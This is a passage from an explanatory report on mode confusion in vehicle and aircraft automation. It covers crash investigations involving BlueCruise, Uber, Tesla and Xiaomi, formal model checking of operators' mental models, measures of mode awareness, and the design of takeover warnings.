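Besides the problems with driver monitoring, the BlueCruise investigators criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using the system, for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, and for not requiring drivers to use the function that adapts the car's speed to the limit. Drivers can set that function to as much as 20 mph over the limit. It was evidently off in the Philadelphia crash, since even at its highest setting it would have held the car to 65 mph. The investigators counted the function's poor integration as a contributing factor. Emergency braking was on in both cars, so drivers' freedom to switch it off did not cause either crash.

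Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also promised to consider the recommendations, which include driver monitoring that adds up short glances. Its statement doesn't really answer the criticism. A cruise control that Ford designed not to respond to a stopped car at 75 mph has not failed when it doesn't respond, and neither has a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds. Equipment that works as designed can be just as dangerous as faulty equipment if the driver expects it to do something else.

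### Tempe: the software and the safety driver

The mismatch is even harder to establish in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, when one of Uber's Volvo test cars hit her. A safety driver in the car was supposed to be supervising Uber's experimental driving system. The NTSB published the sequence of events in its 2019 report.

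| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | It changes the classification several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system begins to plan a slowdown |
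| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new object, and often predicted that she would stay still or move along her lane. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

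Uber had deliberately delayed braking by one second so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies during that second. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down for about 5 seconds, with a television show streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. To stop in time from 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. The alert came 1.2 seconds after that point.

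The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. There is good evidence of where she was looking, but not of what she expected the car to do. She had driven the same route many times, so she may have come to expect that nothing would happen. She may also have known that the car could fail and watched her phone out of boredom. The clearest wrong expectation was Uber's, because its braking design relied on the operator paying attention.

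### Key Largo and Katy: a foot on the accelerator

George McGee testified about his crash near Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, he was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph where the road ended at a junction, then hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

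McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and kept it from braking. This would count as an unintended side effect in Leveson's list of design features that cause mode confusion, since a driver who presses the pedal to go faster also loses the cruise control's braking. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. His testimony clearly describes an expectation mismatch, but he gave it years later, after people had sued him over the crash.

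In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and overriding Autopilot while searching for his phone. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury was assigning legal responsibility, so its percentages do not measure how much the mismatch contributed to the crash.

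Some drivers' statements are harder to reconcile with the data. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 traveling at more than 70 mph on a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. NTSB investigators reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

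Without the pedal data, the crash at Katy might have been recorded as a car driving itself into a house. The data show that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not what he believed. The system may have been on until he overrode it, in which case his statement was partly right. He may also have meant to press the brake. Pressing the accelerator doesn't rule out reliance on the automation, since the driver at Key Largo had his foot on the accelerator while still relying on the car to stop.

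### Anhui: a fast response and too little time

In the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, China, on 29 March 2025, the driver did respond. The car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway at night, with its driver assistance system controlling the steering and speed. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic onto the other carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and the driver and her two passengers died.

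According to the timeline Xiaomi published a few days later, the car warned the driver about distraction 16 minutes before the crash and about having her hands off the wheel 8 minutes before. It then announced an obstacle and began to slow down. About a second later, the driver had taken over and was steering and braking, with the brake pedal less than halfway down. The car hit the barrier between 2 and 4 seconds after the announcement, and Xiaomi put its last recorded speed at about 97 km/h.

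These times imply that the barrier was roughly 60 to 120 metres away when the warning came. From 116 km/h, an average driver in Zhang's collection would need about 162 metres to stop, and a driver who braked fully after one second would need 106 metres. The driver in this crash took over very quickly, but she could have avoided the collision only if the barrier was close to 120 metres away and she had braked as hard as possible.

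If she was watching the road, she might have seen the roadworks before the car warned her, and she may not have acted sooner because she believed the car would handle them. But no published recording shows where she was looking, and the timeline comes from the manufacturer. There is no sign of a mismatch after the warning, since she responded as the warning instructed but ran out of time. The crash added to the pressure for stricter rules in China.

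### Inquiries into Tesla and openpilot

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software gives drivers enough warning. Despite its name, the software is a Level 2 system, and Tesla has since renamed it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The investigation began in 2024 after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system had not alerted drivers to take control. In spring 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars and was still open when the Associated Press reported on it in July 2026.

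These would be silent failures. A driver can see fog, but she can't see how well the car's cameras are working in it. If she expects a warning when they work poorly, she will take the absence of one to mean that they are working well. An inquiry into missing warnings is therefore directly relevant to how a mismatch can arise, though nobody has yet shown that the drivers in these crashes were expecting a warning.

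A second NHTSA inquiry, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while the software was driving. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. The driver's difficulty is different here, because a car about to run a red light may give no sign of it until it fails to slow down, like the car that did not brake on the Volvo track.

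The company comma.ai sells a device that owners fit to cars from other manufacturers, and its openpilot software steers, accelerates and brakes. In 2016, NHTSA ordered the company to provide information about the safety of an earlier product. The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled that product and soon released the software for free. Crashes involving systems that owners install themselves are particularly hard to investigate, because the car's own recorder may not identify the device that was controlling the car.

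### Why crash reports give no rate

None of these cases shows how often drivers crash because they expected the wrong thing, and a longer list of cases wouldn't show it either. A rate needs two numbers:

crash rate = crashes with the system on ÷ miles driven with the system on

The US count of crashes involving Level 2 systems is incomplete. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious, such as a death or an inflated airbag. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

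This does not mean that Teslas are 70 times as dangerous as Fords. A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, and Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars sent wirelessly. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. A manufacturer that collects less data therefore appears to have safer cars. The NTSB concludes that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes.

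Mileage data is missing altogether, because manufacturers do not have to report how far people drive with these systems on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require this, without success. Suppose that one system had 100 crashes in a billion miles and another had 10 crashes in 10 million. The second would look safer in a list of crashes, even though its crash rate would be ten times as high.

Even a complete crash rate would need a fair comparison, because people use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and may switch them off when the driving gets difficult. To get around this, a 2024 study by Cicchino compared some Nissan and BMW models that had the system with similar cars that didn't, whether or not the system was on at the time. It found that Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates beyond what warnings and automatic emergency braking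 had achieved. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and the comparison mixes miles driven with the system on and off.

Researchers would also need better recordings of each crash to find out how many involve a mismatch. In San Antonio, the module meant to store the car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, for unknown reasons. Neither Ford recorded whether its speed-limit function was on. The detailed gaze data cover only 5 seconds, although the man's inattention had evidently begun earlier. No rule in the United States requires manufacturers to record any of this information.

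The largest gap in the evidence concerns drives that end safely. Some owners must misunderstand their cars in the same way as a driver who crashed, and look away just as often, but never encounter a stopped vehicle. Unless researchers can count these owners, they can't tell whether looking away for 14 seconds out of 30 is rare and reckless among BlueCruise users or something many of them do on ordinary drives.

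## Can a mismatch be found before a system is in use?

Engineers can look for a mismatch while the system is still a design. They describe what the system will do and what a sensible operator would expect it to do, then have a computer search for events after which the two descriptions differ. This method suits an autopilot because engineers wrote its rules and can write them out again. It is much harder to use on a car that has learned to drive from examples.

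### How the search works

The method treats the system as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and of the events that move it from one state to another. A light switch, for instance, has two states and one event. The procedure that Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, explains has four steps:

1. Write the system as a state machine. Only mode changes matter, so most of the physics can stay out. The machine needs to know whether an aircraft is close to its target altitude, for example, but not the altitude itself.
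2. Write the operator's mental model as a second, simpler state machine.
3. Write a rule for when the two machines count as agreeing.
4. Run both machines on the same events, in every possible order, and check the rule after each event.

The last step is possible because the number of states is finite. The program tries every event from the starting state, notes each new combination of states it reaches, and tries every event from each of those. It stops when it finds no new combinations. If the rule fails, the program prints the events that led to the failure. Computer scientists call this kind of search model checking.

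Manufacturers can also have test pilots fly a new design in a simulator. A test pilot behaves much more like an airline pilot than a few lines of code do, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware that completely searching a simplified model generally finds more problems than partially testing the real system. He wants the search to supplement pilot tests, not replace them.

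### The autopilot that "didn't arm"

Rushby's example is one of the cases Palmer reported in 1995 from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet. A controller then told them to climb to 5,000 feet.

The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot's panel. This armed an altitude limit, labelled ALT, which makes the autopilot stop climbing there. He chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute and, at 4,000 feet, switched to a mode that holds the airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot changed by itself to capture mode, labelled ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this change disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second after that, the captain set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, so it would no longer stop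 the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed through its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The only sign of trouble was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small display window. Nobody could have reacted in a tenth of a second, so the captain would have had to notice the missing letters during the next 15 seconds or so. His explanation that the limit had never armed was also wrong, because it had armed and then disarmed. He presumably believed that a limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it, so that the aircraft could miss the altitude only if the limit had never been armed.

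Rushby turned this into two state machines, one for the autopilot and one for the pilot's model of it. The first has four modes (vertical speed, airspeed, capture and hold) and a limit that is either armed or not. The second records only whether the climb has a limit.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the altitude button | Arms the limit, or disarms it if it was armed | The climb now has a limit, or no longer has one |
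| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed | Changes to that mode | The limit stays as it was |
| Pilot selects hold | Changes to hold | The limit stays as it was |
| Aircraft gets near the target altitude | If the limit is armed, changes to capture and disarms it | The limit stays as it was |
| Aircraft reaches the target altitude | Changes to hold if it was in capture or the limit was armed, and disarms the limit | The limit has done its job and is off |

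The autopilot will stop the climb if the limit is armed or if it is already in capture mode. The two machines therefore agree when:

pilot expects a limit = (limit is armed) or (mode is capture)

The program needed 0.24 seconds on a PC of the late 1990s to find a sequence that breaks this rule.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Limit armed? | Will it stop the climb? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
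| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the target | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

Leveson and Palmer had found this problem by examining a formal description by hand, and they proposed keeping the limit armed until the autopilot goes into hold. When Rushby added their repair to his machine, the program found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who selected hold on the way up would disarm the limit without knowing it. After he reversed that part of the repair, the program found another, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude button again during capture would think she had cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, and the program found no more errors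 in the seven states it could reach.

That last repair is less convincing than the clean result suggests. In Rushby's description, the pilot's model ignores the button during capture too. The proof therefore assumes that she knows about an exception, and the exception depends on a mode that her model originally left out. A button that sometimes does nothing is also on Leveson's list of confusing design features. (Rushby says he has no idea whether his machine matches the real MD-88, since he only wanted to explain the method.)

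He also tried a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether she has set a limit. As expected, the program found many disagreements. He then added a light that shows whether the limit is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. With this change, her model was correct after each of her own actions, but few real pilots would check a light that consistently.

### Three kinds of defect

According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), Degani and Heymann also build the two machines separately, combine them, and search the combined states for three kinds of defect. Let *q* be the state of the system and *u* the state of the operator's model after the same events. Let *E*(*q*) be the actions that would change the system's mode at that point, and *E*(*u*) the actions that would change it according to her model.

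| Defect | In plain words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error state | She thinks the system is in one mode and it is in another | mode(*u*) ≠ mode(*q*) | The MD-88 captain after he adjusted the climb rate |
| Blocking state | An action would change the mode, but her model doesn't include this | *E*(*q*) ⊄ *E*(*u*) | A driver who doesn't know that pressing the accelerator stops her cruise control from braking |
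| Augmenting state | Her model includes a mode change that the system won't make | *E*(*u*) ⊄ *E*(*q*) | A driver who tries to switch on Level 3 in a city where it isn't available |

A system can also seem to respond inconsistently. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, gives the example of the electric motor that trims the aircraft. If the autopilot fails and keeps trimming the nose down, the pilot can stop the motor by pulling back on the control column, which triggers a switch under the floor. MCAS disabled that switch while it was active, because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling back. The designers could predict the result in each case, but a pilot who didn't know which system was moving the trim could not, because pulling back sometimes stopped the motor and sometimes didn't. No simple mental model would have been right, so the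 fault was in the design. Barshi and colleagues drew their diagram after both accidents, but they argue that it could have revealed the problem during design.

### Mode confusion as a broken specification

Engineers often check a program against a specification, which states what the program must and must not do. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the operator's mental model as the specification and the system as the program. Mode confusion then occurs when the system, as the operator perceives it, does something her model rules out or fails to do something it requires. For example, after someone dials a number, a phone must give a ringing or busy tone and must not start ringing itself.

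Let *R* be the system's behaviour as she perceives it and *M* the behaviour she expects to perceive, both limited to what matters for safety. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), which means that after the sequence *s* the system may refuse every event in the set *X*. There is no mode confusion if:

traces(*R*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*R*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

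Computer scientists then say that *R* refines *M*, and write *M* ⊑ *R*. Mode confusion occurs when *R* does not refine *M*, written *M* ⋢ *R*. On the MD-88, the first condition failed because the climb past 5,000 feet was in *R* but not in *M*. On the Volvo test track, the second condition failed because the car's refusal to brake was in *R*, but in the *M* of the drivers who crashed, the car had to brake.

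Most earlier methods required the two descriptions to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the system stays within what the operator expects, so her model may be vaguer than the system. If she knows that the car will slow down within three seconds but not exactly when, she isn't confused when it takes two. This seems right and prevents many pointless alarms. But it also means an operator who expects nothing in particular can never count as confused, however badly she would cope. Bredereke and Lankenau do recognise that someone with a very vague model has to keep many possibilities in mind and may lose track of them.

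They tried their definition on an electric wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself while its user points a joystick. The check revealed three kinds of confusion:

- The user can't see behind him. When the back of the chair swings out in a curve, it may brake for an obstacle he doesn't know about.
- He feels the chair's movements with a delay, so he may give a second command before he has noticed the effect of the first.
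- He thought the steering always returned to straight ahead when the chair stood still, which it does not.

Bredereke and Lankenau noticed the first confusion while writing down what the user could see, and the program found the other two, which were new to them. After they corrected the user's beliefs about his vision and the steering, and assumed that his senses were fast enough, the program proved that no confusions remained. The proof holds for this one user as long as his beliefs stay the same, and a manufacturer could not correct every buyer's beliefs so easily.

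### What the search leaves out

The wheelchair's user was Lankenau himself. He had seen the software's source code, but he says he drove with a simpler, intuitive model, which he wrote down directly in formal code. Most operators can't do this, so engineers must work from training manuals, interviews or observation. A manual describes what operators should believe. People may say one thing in an interview and then act on another, and their models change as they learn and forget. Engineers can describe the machine because they design it, but models of people are considerably harder to build than models of machines or their surroundings, according to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023).

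Operators also don't share one model. For example, Mauro and colleagues asked pilots about altitude capture and got very different explanations. Rushby argues that any plausible model will do, because he is looking for error-prone designs. If a design conflicts with a sensible reading of its own manual, the manufacturer should want to know. This justifies using the method to find problems, but a clean result isn't proof of safety, because other pilots may hold beliefs that the search didn't cover.

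The number of states also doubles with each independent yes-or-no setting, so twenty settings have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion. Bredereke and Lankenau could not check their detailed description of the wheelchair, so they had to simplify it, for instance by reducing 127 possible speed commands to "standing still", "slow" and "fast". That left around 100,000 states, which is manageable, since Rushby calls tens of millions routine. But whoever simplifies the system has to decide which differences matter, and the check will miss any surprise that depends on a difference they removed.

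Many of the disagreements that a search finds are harmless. The wheelchair user's delayed senses broke the formal rule, but the chair goes no faster than 6 km/h, so he can easily recover. Simplified models can also do things that are physically impossible. In Rushby's, an aircraft can reach its altitude before it gets near it. People therefore have to decide which results could matter, and two later papers may help with this. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation of the pilot and aircraft over time. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds the probability of human error, so that an engineer can ask how likely a problem is as well as whether it can occur.

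It is also easier to find a problem that is already known to exist. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that Rushby's analysis and Leveson and Palmer's were both retrospective, and so was the analysis of the 737 MAX. NASA supported some work that was not prompted by a particular incident. For example, *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) examined a flight guidance system for possible sources of confusion. The best evidence that the method can find new problems is still rather modest. It consists of the flaws found in the repaired MD-88 design and the problems with the wheelchair that its developers had missed.

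### Measuring what drivers believe

Researchers have to test operators to find out what they believe. Sarter and Woods questioned pilots during a simulated flight, and others have watched what drivers do or where they look. Researchers who study cars usually aim to measure mode awareness, which roughly means knowing which mode is active and what it requires.

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, know of no standard test for mode awareness. Researchers disagree on whether the term covers only the active mode or every mode the car offers. Plum and Shi draw on a distinction by Kurpiers and colleagues between knowing what each mode does and knowing which one is active. A driver can have either kind of knowledge without the other, so a single score for both would not show a manufacturer what to change.

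| Measure | Usual sign of mode awareness | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | She names the active mode and her duties | The question made her check the display |
| Behaviour | She does what the mode requires, or takes over when the system makes a mistake | Luck, habit, or a display that prompted her |
| Gaze | She watches the road in Level 2 | She distrusts all automation, or is looking without taking anything in |

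Plum and Shi object mainly to inferring a belief from behaviour. Suppose a driver in a Level 2 car answers a text message from her husband. She may think the car is in Level 3. Or she may know it is in Level 2 and have decided the message is more important. In the second case, she is misusing the system but isn't confused about which level it is in.

How much her texting reveals depends on how common each case is. Suppose that 20% of drivers are confused about the mode, that 60% of the confused drivers text, and that 20% of the others do too. Then:

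confused and texting = 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of all drivers

not confused and texting = 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% of all drivers

share of texting drivers who are confused = 12 ÷ (12 + 16) ≈ 43%

With these made-up figures, a researcher who counted every texting driver as confused would be wrong about most of them. She would also miss the 8% of drivers who are confused but do not text.

Plum and Shi present an argument rather than new data, so they don't show how often published studies have made this mistake. Their doubts are reasonable, though, since the crashes on the Volvo test track and in San Antonio also suggest that gaze is a poor measure of what a driver understands.

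One recommendation is to combine several measures of driver confusion, but this helps only if the measures go wrong for different reasons. A bored driver may look away, let go of the wheel and react late. All three measures would then suggest that she is confused, although she may know exactly which mode the car is in. It is more useful to combine measures of behaviour with the driver's own explanation, as Novakazi and colleagues did when they compared video of each error with what the driver said. Researchers can also compare the same driver in two modes. Someone who understands the difference should pick up her phone more often in Level 3 than in Level 2. If she uses it equally often in both, she either doesn't know the difference or doesn't care about it, and the researcher can ask her which.

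### When nobody wrote the rules

All the systems in these formal checks follow rules that somebody wrote, as does Ford's BlueCruise. Rushby suggests writing an instruction manual as a state machine and comparing it with the real system. This could in principle have revealed, before the car went on sale, that Ford's manual leaves out the exception for stationary vehicles.

A neural network that has learned to drive has no such rule to compare. During training, a computer adjusts a great many numerical weights until the network's driving resembles the examples or scores well by some measure. The finished network turns camera images into a path, or directly into steering and speed. It may consistently fail to slow down for certain stationary vehicles even though no exception for them is written anywhere.

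The car that the network drives still has ordinary modes. It is on or off, in Level 2 or Level 3, and it issues a takeover request under certain conditions. Engineers can check these modes and conditions in the same way as the MD-88's autopilot, and they should, because many of the drivers in Novakazi's study confused the two levels. But this check doesn't cover much of what a driver needs to predict, such as whether the car will stop for the cyclist ahead.

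A complete search of the network's possible inputs is out of the question. A single grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take this many forms:

256^1,000,000 ≈ 10^2,408,240

Rushby had a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because an aircraft can be at any of thousands of altitudes. He sorted the altitudes into "near the target" and "not near", which was safe because the autopilot's rule for entering capture mode depended only on that distinction. Nobody can sort camera images as confidently without knowing which differences the network responds to.

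Engineers can instead test a sample of situations, but this gives much weaker assurance. If *n* independent tests produce no surprises, the true rate of surprises could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). After 3,000 such tests, one situation in 1,000 might still surprise the driver, even if the tests resemble ordinary driving. Wang and Pinto cite an estimate that an automated car would have to drive billions of miles in realistic conditions to show statistically that it is safe. They therefore favour using simulation and formal proof to reduce road testing.

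A simulation of this kind also needs a simulated operator. Wang and Pinto surveyed the available models for future aircraft that use more artificial intelligence, including single-pilot airliners. Many of the models depend on states such as trust, workload and boredom, which researchers find hard to define and cannot measure directly. Models of how drivers respond to what they see may be easier to apply to a learned system. Mole and colleagues, for example, predicted takeovers from how soon the car would leave its lane, so their model could work without a list of modes. But the model describes when a driver responds to a drift that has begun, not what she expected beforehand.

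Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, suggest a more modest standard that could also be useful here. They accept that nobody can know everything a complex system might do, so they require only that the operator's knowledge be sound and adequate. It is sound if what she thinks she knows is true, and adequate if she can always tell when the system is doing something wrong. They did not have learned driving in mind, but a driver who can't predict a network in detail might still meet the second requirement if its mistakes are obvious in time.

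In Moses and Shamo's framework, an operator can distinguish two situations only if something available to her differs between them, and often nothing does. While the warning light for low brake fluid stays off, a driver can't tell a sound brake system from one that has just begun to leak. Similarly, she can't tell that a car has failed to detect an obstacle until it should start braking. If that leaves her less time than she needs to take over, her knowledge is inadequate, however carefully she watches.

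Researchers could test people's expectations of a learned system by stopping a recorded drive just before the car acts, asking people what it will do next, and comparing their answers with what it did. This requires no list of modes and would show which situations people misjudge. But it would probably overestimate how well people predict the car on the road, because someone who has just been asked what the car will do is thinking about it, unlike a driver after thirty uneventful minutes.

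The results might also apply only to the version of the network that people saw. Rushby proposes checking the mental model that suits one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another, such as the A340, to find what pilots need to relearn. After a software update, drivers can face the same problem in the same car. If the system uses written rules, engineers can compare the old and new versions and list every difference their model includes. If it uses a retrained network, they can replay recorded drives through both versions, but they will find only the differences that show up in those recordings.

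## Which changes in design help the operator take over?

Checking a design can remove some mismatches before anyone flies or drives the system, but others will remain, especially in a car that has learned to drive from examples. Designers also try to help the operator notice a mismatch sooner, respond to it better, or avoid the need to respond. Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can work, because a poor mental model needs a different remedy from poor information about the automation's current state. A clearer display of the target altitude helps a pilot who has lost track of it, but not one who doesn't know that the autopilot ignores new inputs during altitude capture.

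Operators don't always need to take over completely. Trippe and Mauro point out that pilots can recover from a surprise without going back to manual control. For instance, a pilot who has entered the wrong altitude may only have to correct it.

### Showing what the system is doing

The most direct way to prevent mode confusion is to have fewer modes. Five modes make ten pairs that an operator could mix up, and ten modes make 45. But designers usually added each mode for a reason, so removing one may remove a protection or a useful function. Sometimes making two modes look different is enough. At Strasbourg, showing the descent rate as "3300" instead of "33" would have made it look much less like an angle of 3.3 degrees, without removing either mode.

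A display can also warn the operator that the automation is close to its limits. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 40 drivers, who each drove a simulated Level 2 car in three sessions over three weeks. The automation sometimes switched off in sharp bends, fog or traffic jams, or where the lane markings had worn away. Half the drivers had a basic visual display. The others had a halo that changed size and colour as the car approached a limit, with an icon and text that gave the reason and the action to take. They also heard sounds and felt feedback through the steering wheel.

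| | Display of limits | Basic display |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system does not work in every bend (0–10) | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Knew that the cruise control cannot always brake hard enough (0–10) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Median change in trust from first to last session | +1 | 0 |
| Workload score | 21.6 | 16.2 |

The richer display improved what drivers knew about bends and traffic jams, but not about fog. Oddly, fog was the only condition in which it improved their driving after the automation switched off. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about the system from the text and icons, while the halo, which they could see without looking straight at it, helped them act. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the halo, text, sounds and steering feedback at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

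The extra workload is not very worrying, since both groups rated their workload as low and it fell with practice. The increase in trust is harder to judge. Some of it may have been justified, because the drivers understood the system better. But their driving had hardly improved, and on the Volvo test track every driver who crashed had reported high trust. A display that increases trust more than skill could make an unannounced failure more dangerous.

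The richer display also did not help drivers learn which function had switched off. In this car, the steering assistance could stop alone or together with the cruise control. The display highlighted a different area in each case, but drivers may not have noticed the difference. This is a reason to always hand back both functions, although the driver would then have more to do at once.

Other displays show what the car is about to do. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (El Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which an LED strip made drivers more aware of the situation by showing the direction of a conflict and the car's planned path. Such a display lets a driver compare the car's plan with her own before the car acts, which the drivers on the Volvo track could not do.

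All these displays depend on what the car has detected. If the car misses a stopped vehicle, its display may show a clear road and no uncertainty. A picture of the vehicles it has detected could be more useful, since the driver might notice that one is missing. However, she would have to compare the display with the road, spot the difference and brake within a few seconds.

### Earlier requests and clearer instructions

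Drivers can touch the controls long before they understand the traffic around them. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people needed at least 7 seconds of video to grasp the basic layout of a traffic situation. Their estimates of other vehicles' speeds were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. A staged warning is meant to provide this time by first telling the driver to pay attention and only later to take over.

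In a simulator experiment by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 32 drivers played Tetris on a phone while the car drove at 100 km/h. The car played the message "attention please" and then, 7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle, "take over please". The gap between the two messages was 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Drivers took over faster with gaps of 5 and 7 seconds than with 3 or 9, and considered these gaps more appropriate. The researchers recommend 5 seconds, which best combined getting the hands back on the wheel quickly with understanding the situation.

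The 9-second gap gave drivers the most total time, so its poor result suggests that people can lose concentration again if nothing happens after the first message. The experiment did not compare staged warnings with single ones, but Zhang, Zeng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which staged warnings did better. In one, drivers took over faster and stayed further from a collision when they were asked to monitor the road before a possible takeover request.

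But every first warning in the Tetris experiment was followed by a real obstacle, and there was no other traffic. On a real road, a car that gives its first warning 12 seconds ahead at 100 km/h has to identify a problem 333 metres away, and it will make more mistakes at that range. A driver who repeatedly looks up and finds no obstacle learns to ignore the first warning, and then the staged warning is no better than a single one. Staged warnings are therefore most promising for handovers the car can predict from a map, such as at the end of the motorway section on which the system works.

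A takeover request can also include an instruction. El Jouhri and colleagues compared a request that used only sound with one that added coloured lighting and a screen showing a brake pedal and the word "Brake". Their 45 participants responded faster to the fuller request and found their task clearer. Red lighting seemed more urgent to them than blue, but the colour did not significantly affect how they took over. Braking was the right response in all four emergencies, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow a wrong instruction. The word and the lights were also added together, so their effects can't be separated.

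Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested the instruction by itself. Their 45 participants watched videos of a car on a four-lane road. A cue indicated either which they would have to change, lane or speed, or only that they would have to change one of the two. A sign then showed the new lane or speed, and they pressed a left or right button. In half the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. This interruption stood in for an event such as a phone call arriving just after a takeover request.

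| Average | Result |
|---|---|
| Response after a specific cue | 585 ms |
| Response after a general cue | 628 ms |
| Advantage of the specific cue, no interruption | 50 ms |
| Advantage of the specific cue, after an interruption | 37 ms |

With an interruption, the specific cue still helped, though less than without one, and it had no significant effect on errors. The researchers had thought an interruption might make a specific cue worse than a general one, because people would have to suppress the action they had prepared.

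The 43-millisecond advantage is reliable but tiny, since a car at 110 km/h travels only 1.3 metres in that time. The interruption itself would matter much more in a real car. Participants took about 0.77 seconds to answer the word question, during which a car at the same speed travels 24 metres, and the response times in the table don't include this delay. Berger and colleagues recommend that cars mute music and block phone calls when they issue a takeover request, which seems sensible and has little downside.

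A specific instruction is only as good as the automated system's assessment of the situation. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, "change lanes" would have been dangerous advice for a driver who did not know about the car in her blind spot. If the system can determine that braking is safe and necessary, it could usually brake by itself instead of telling the driver to.

### Breaking the operator's fixation

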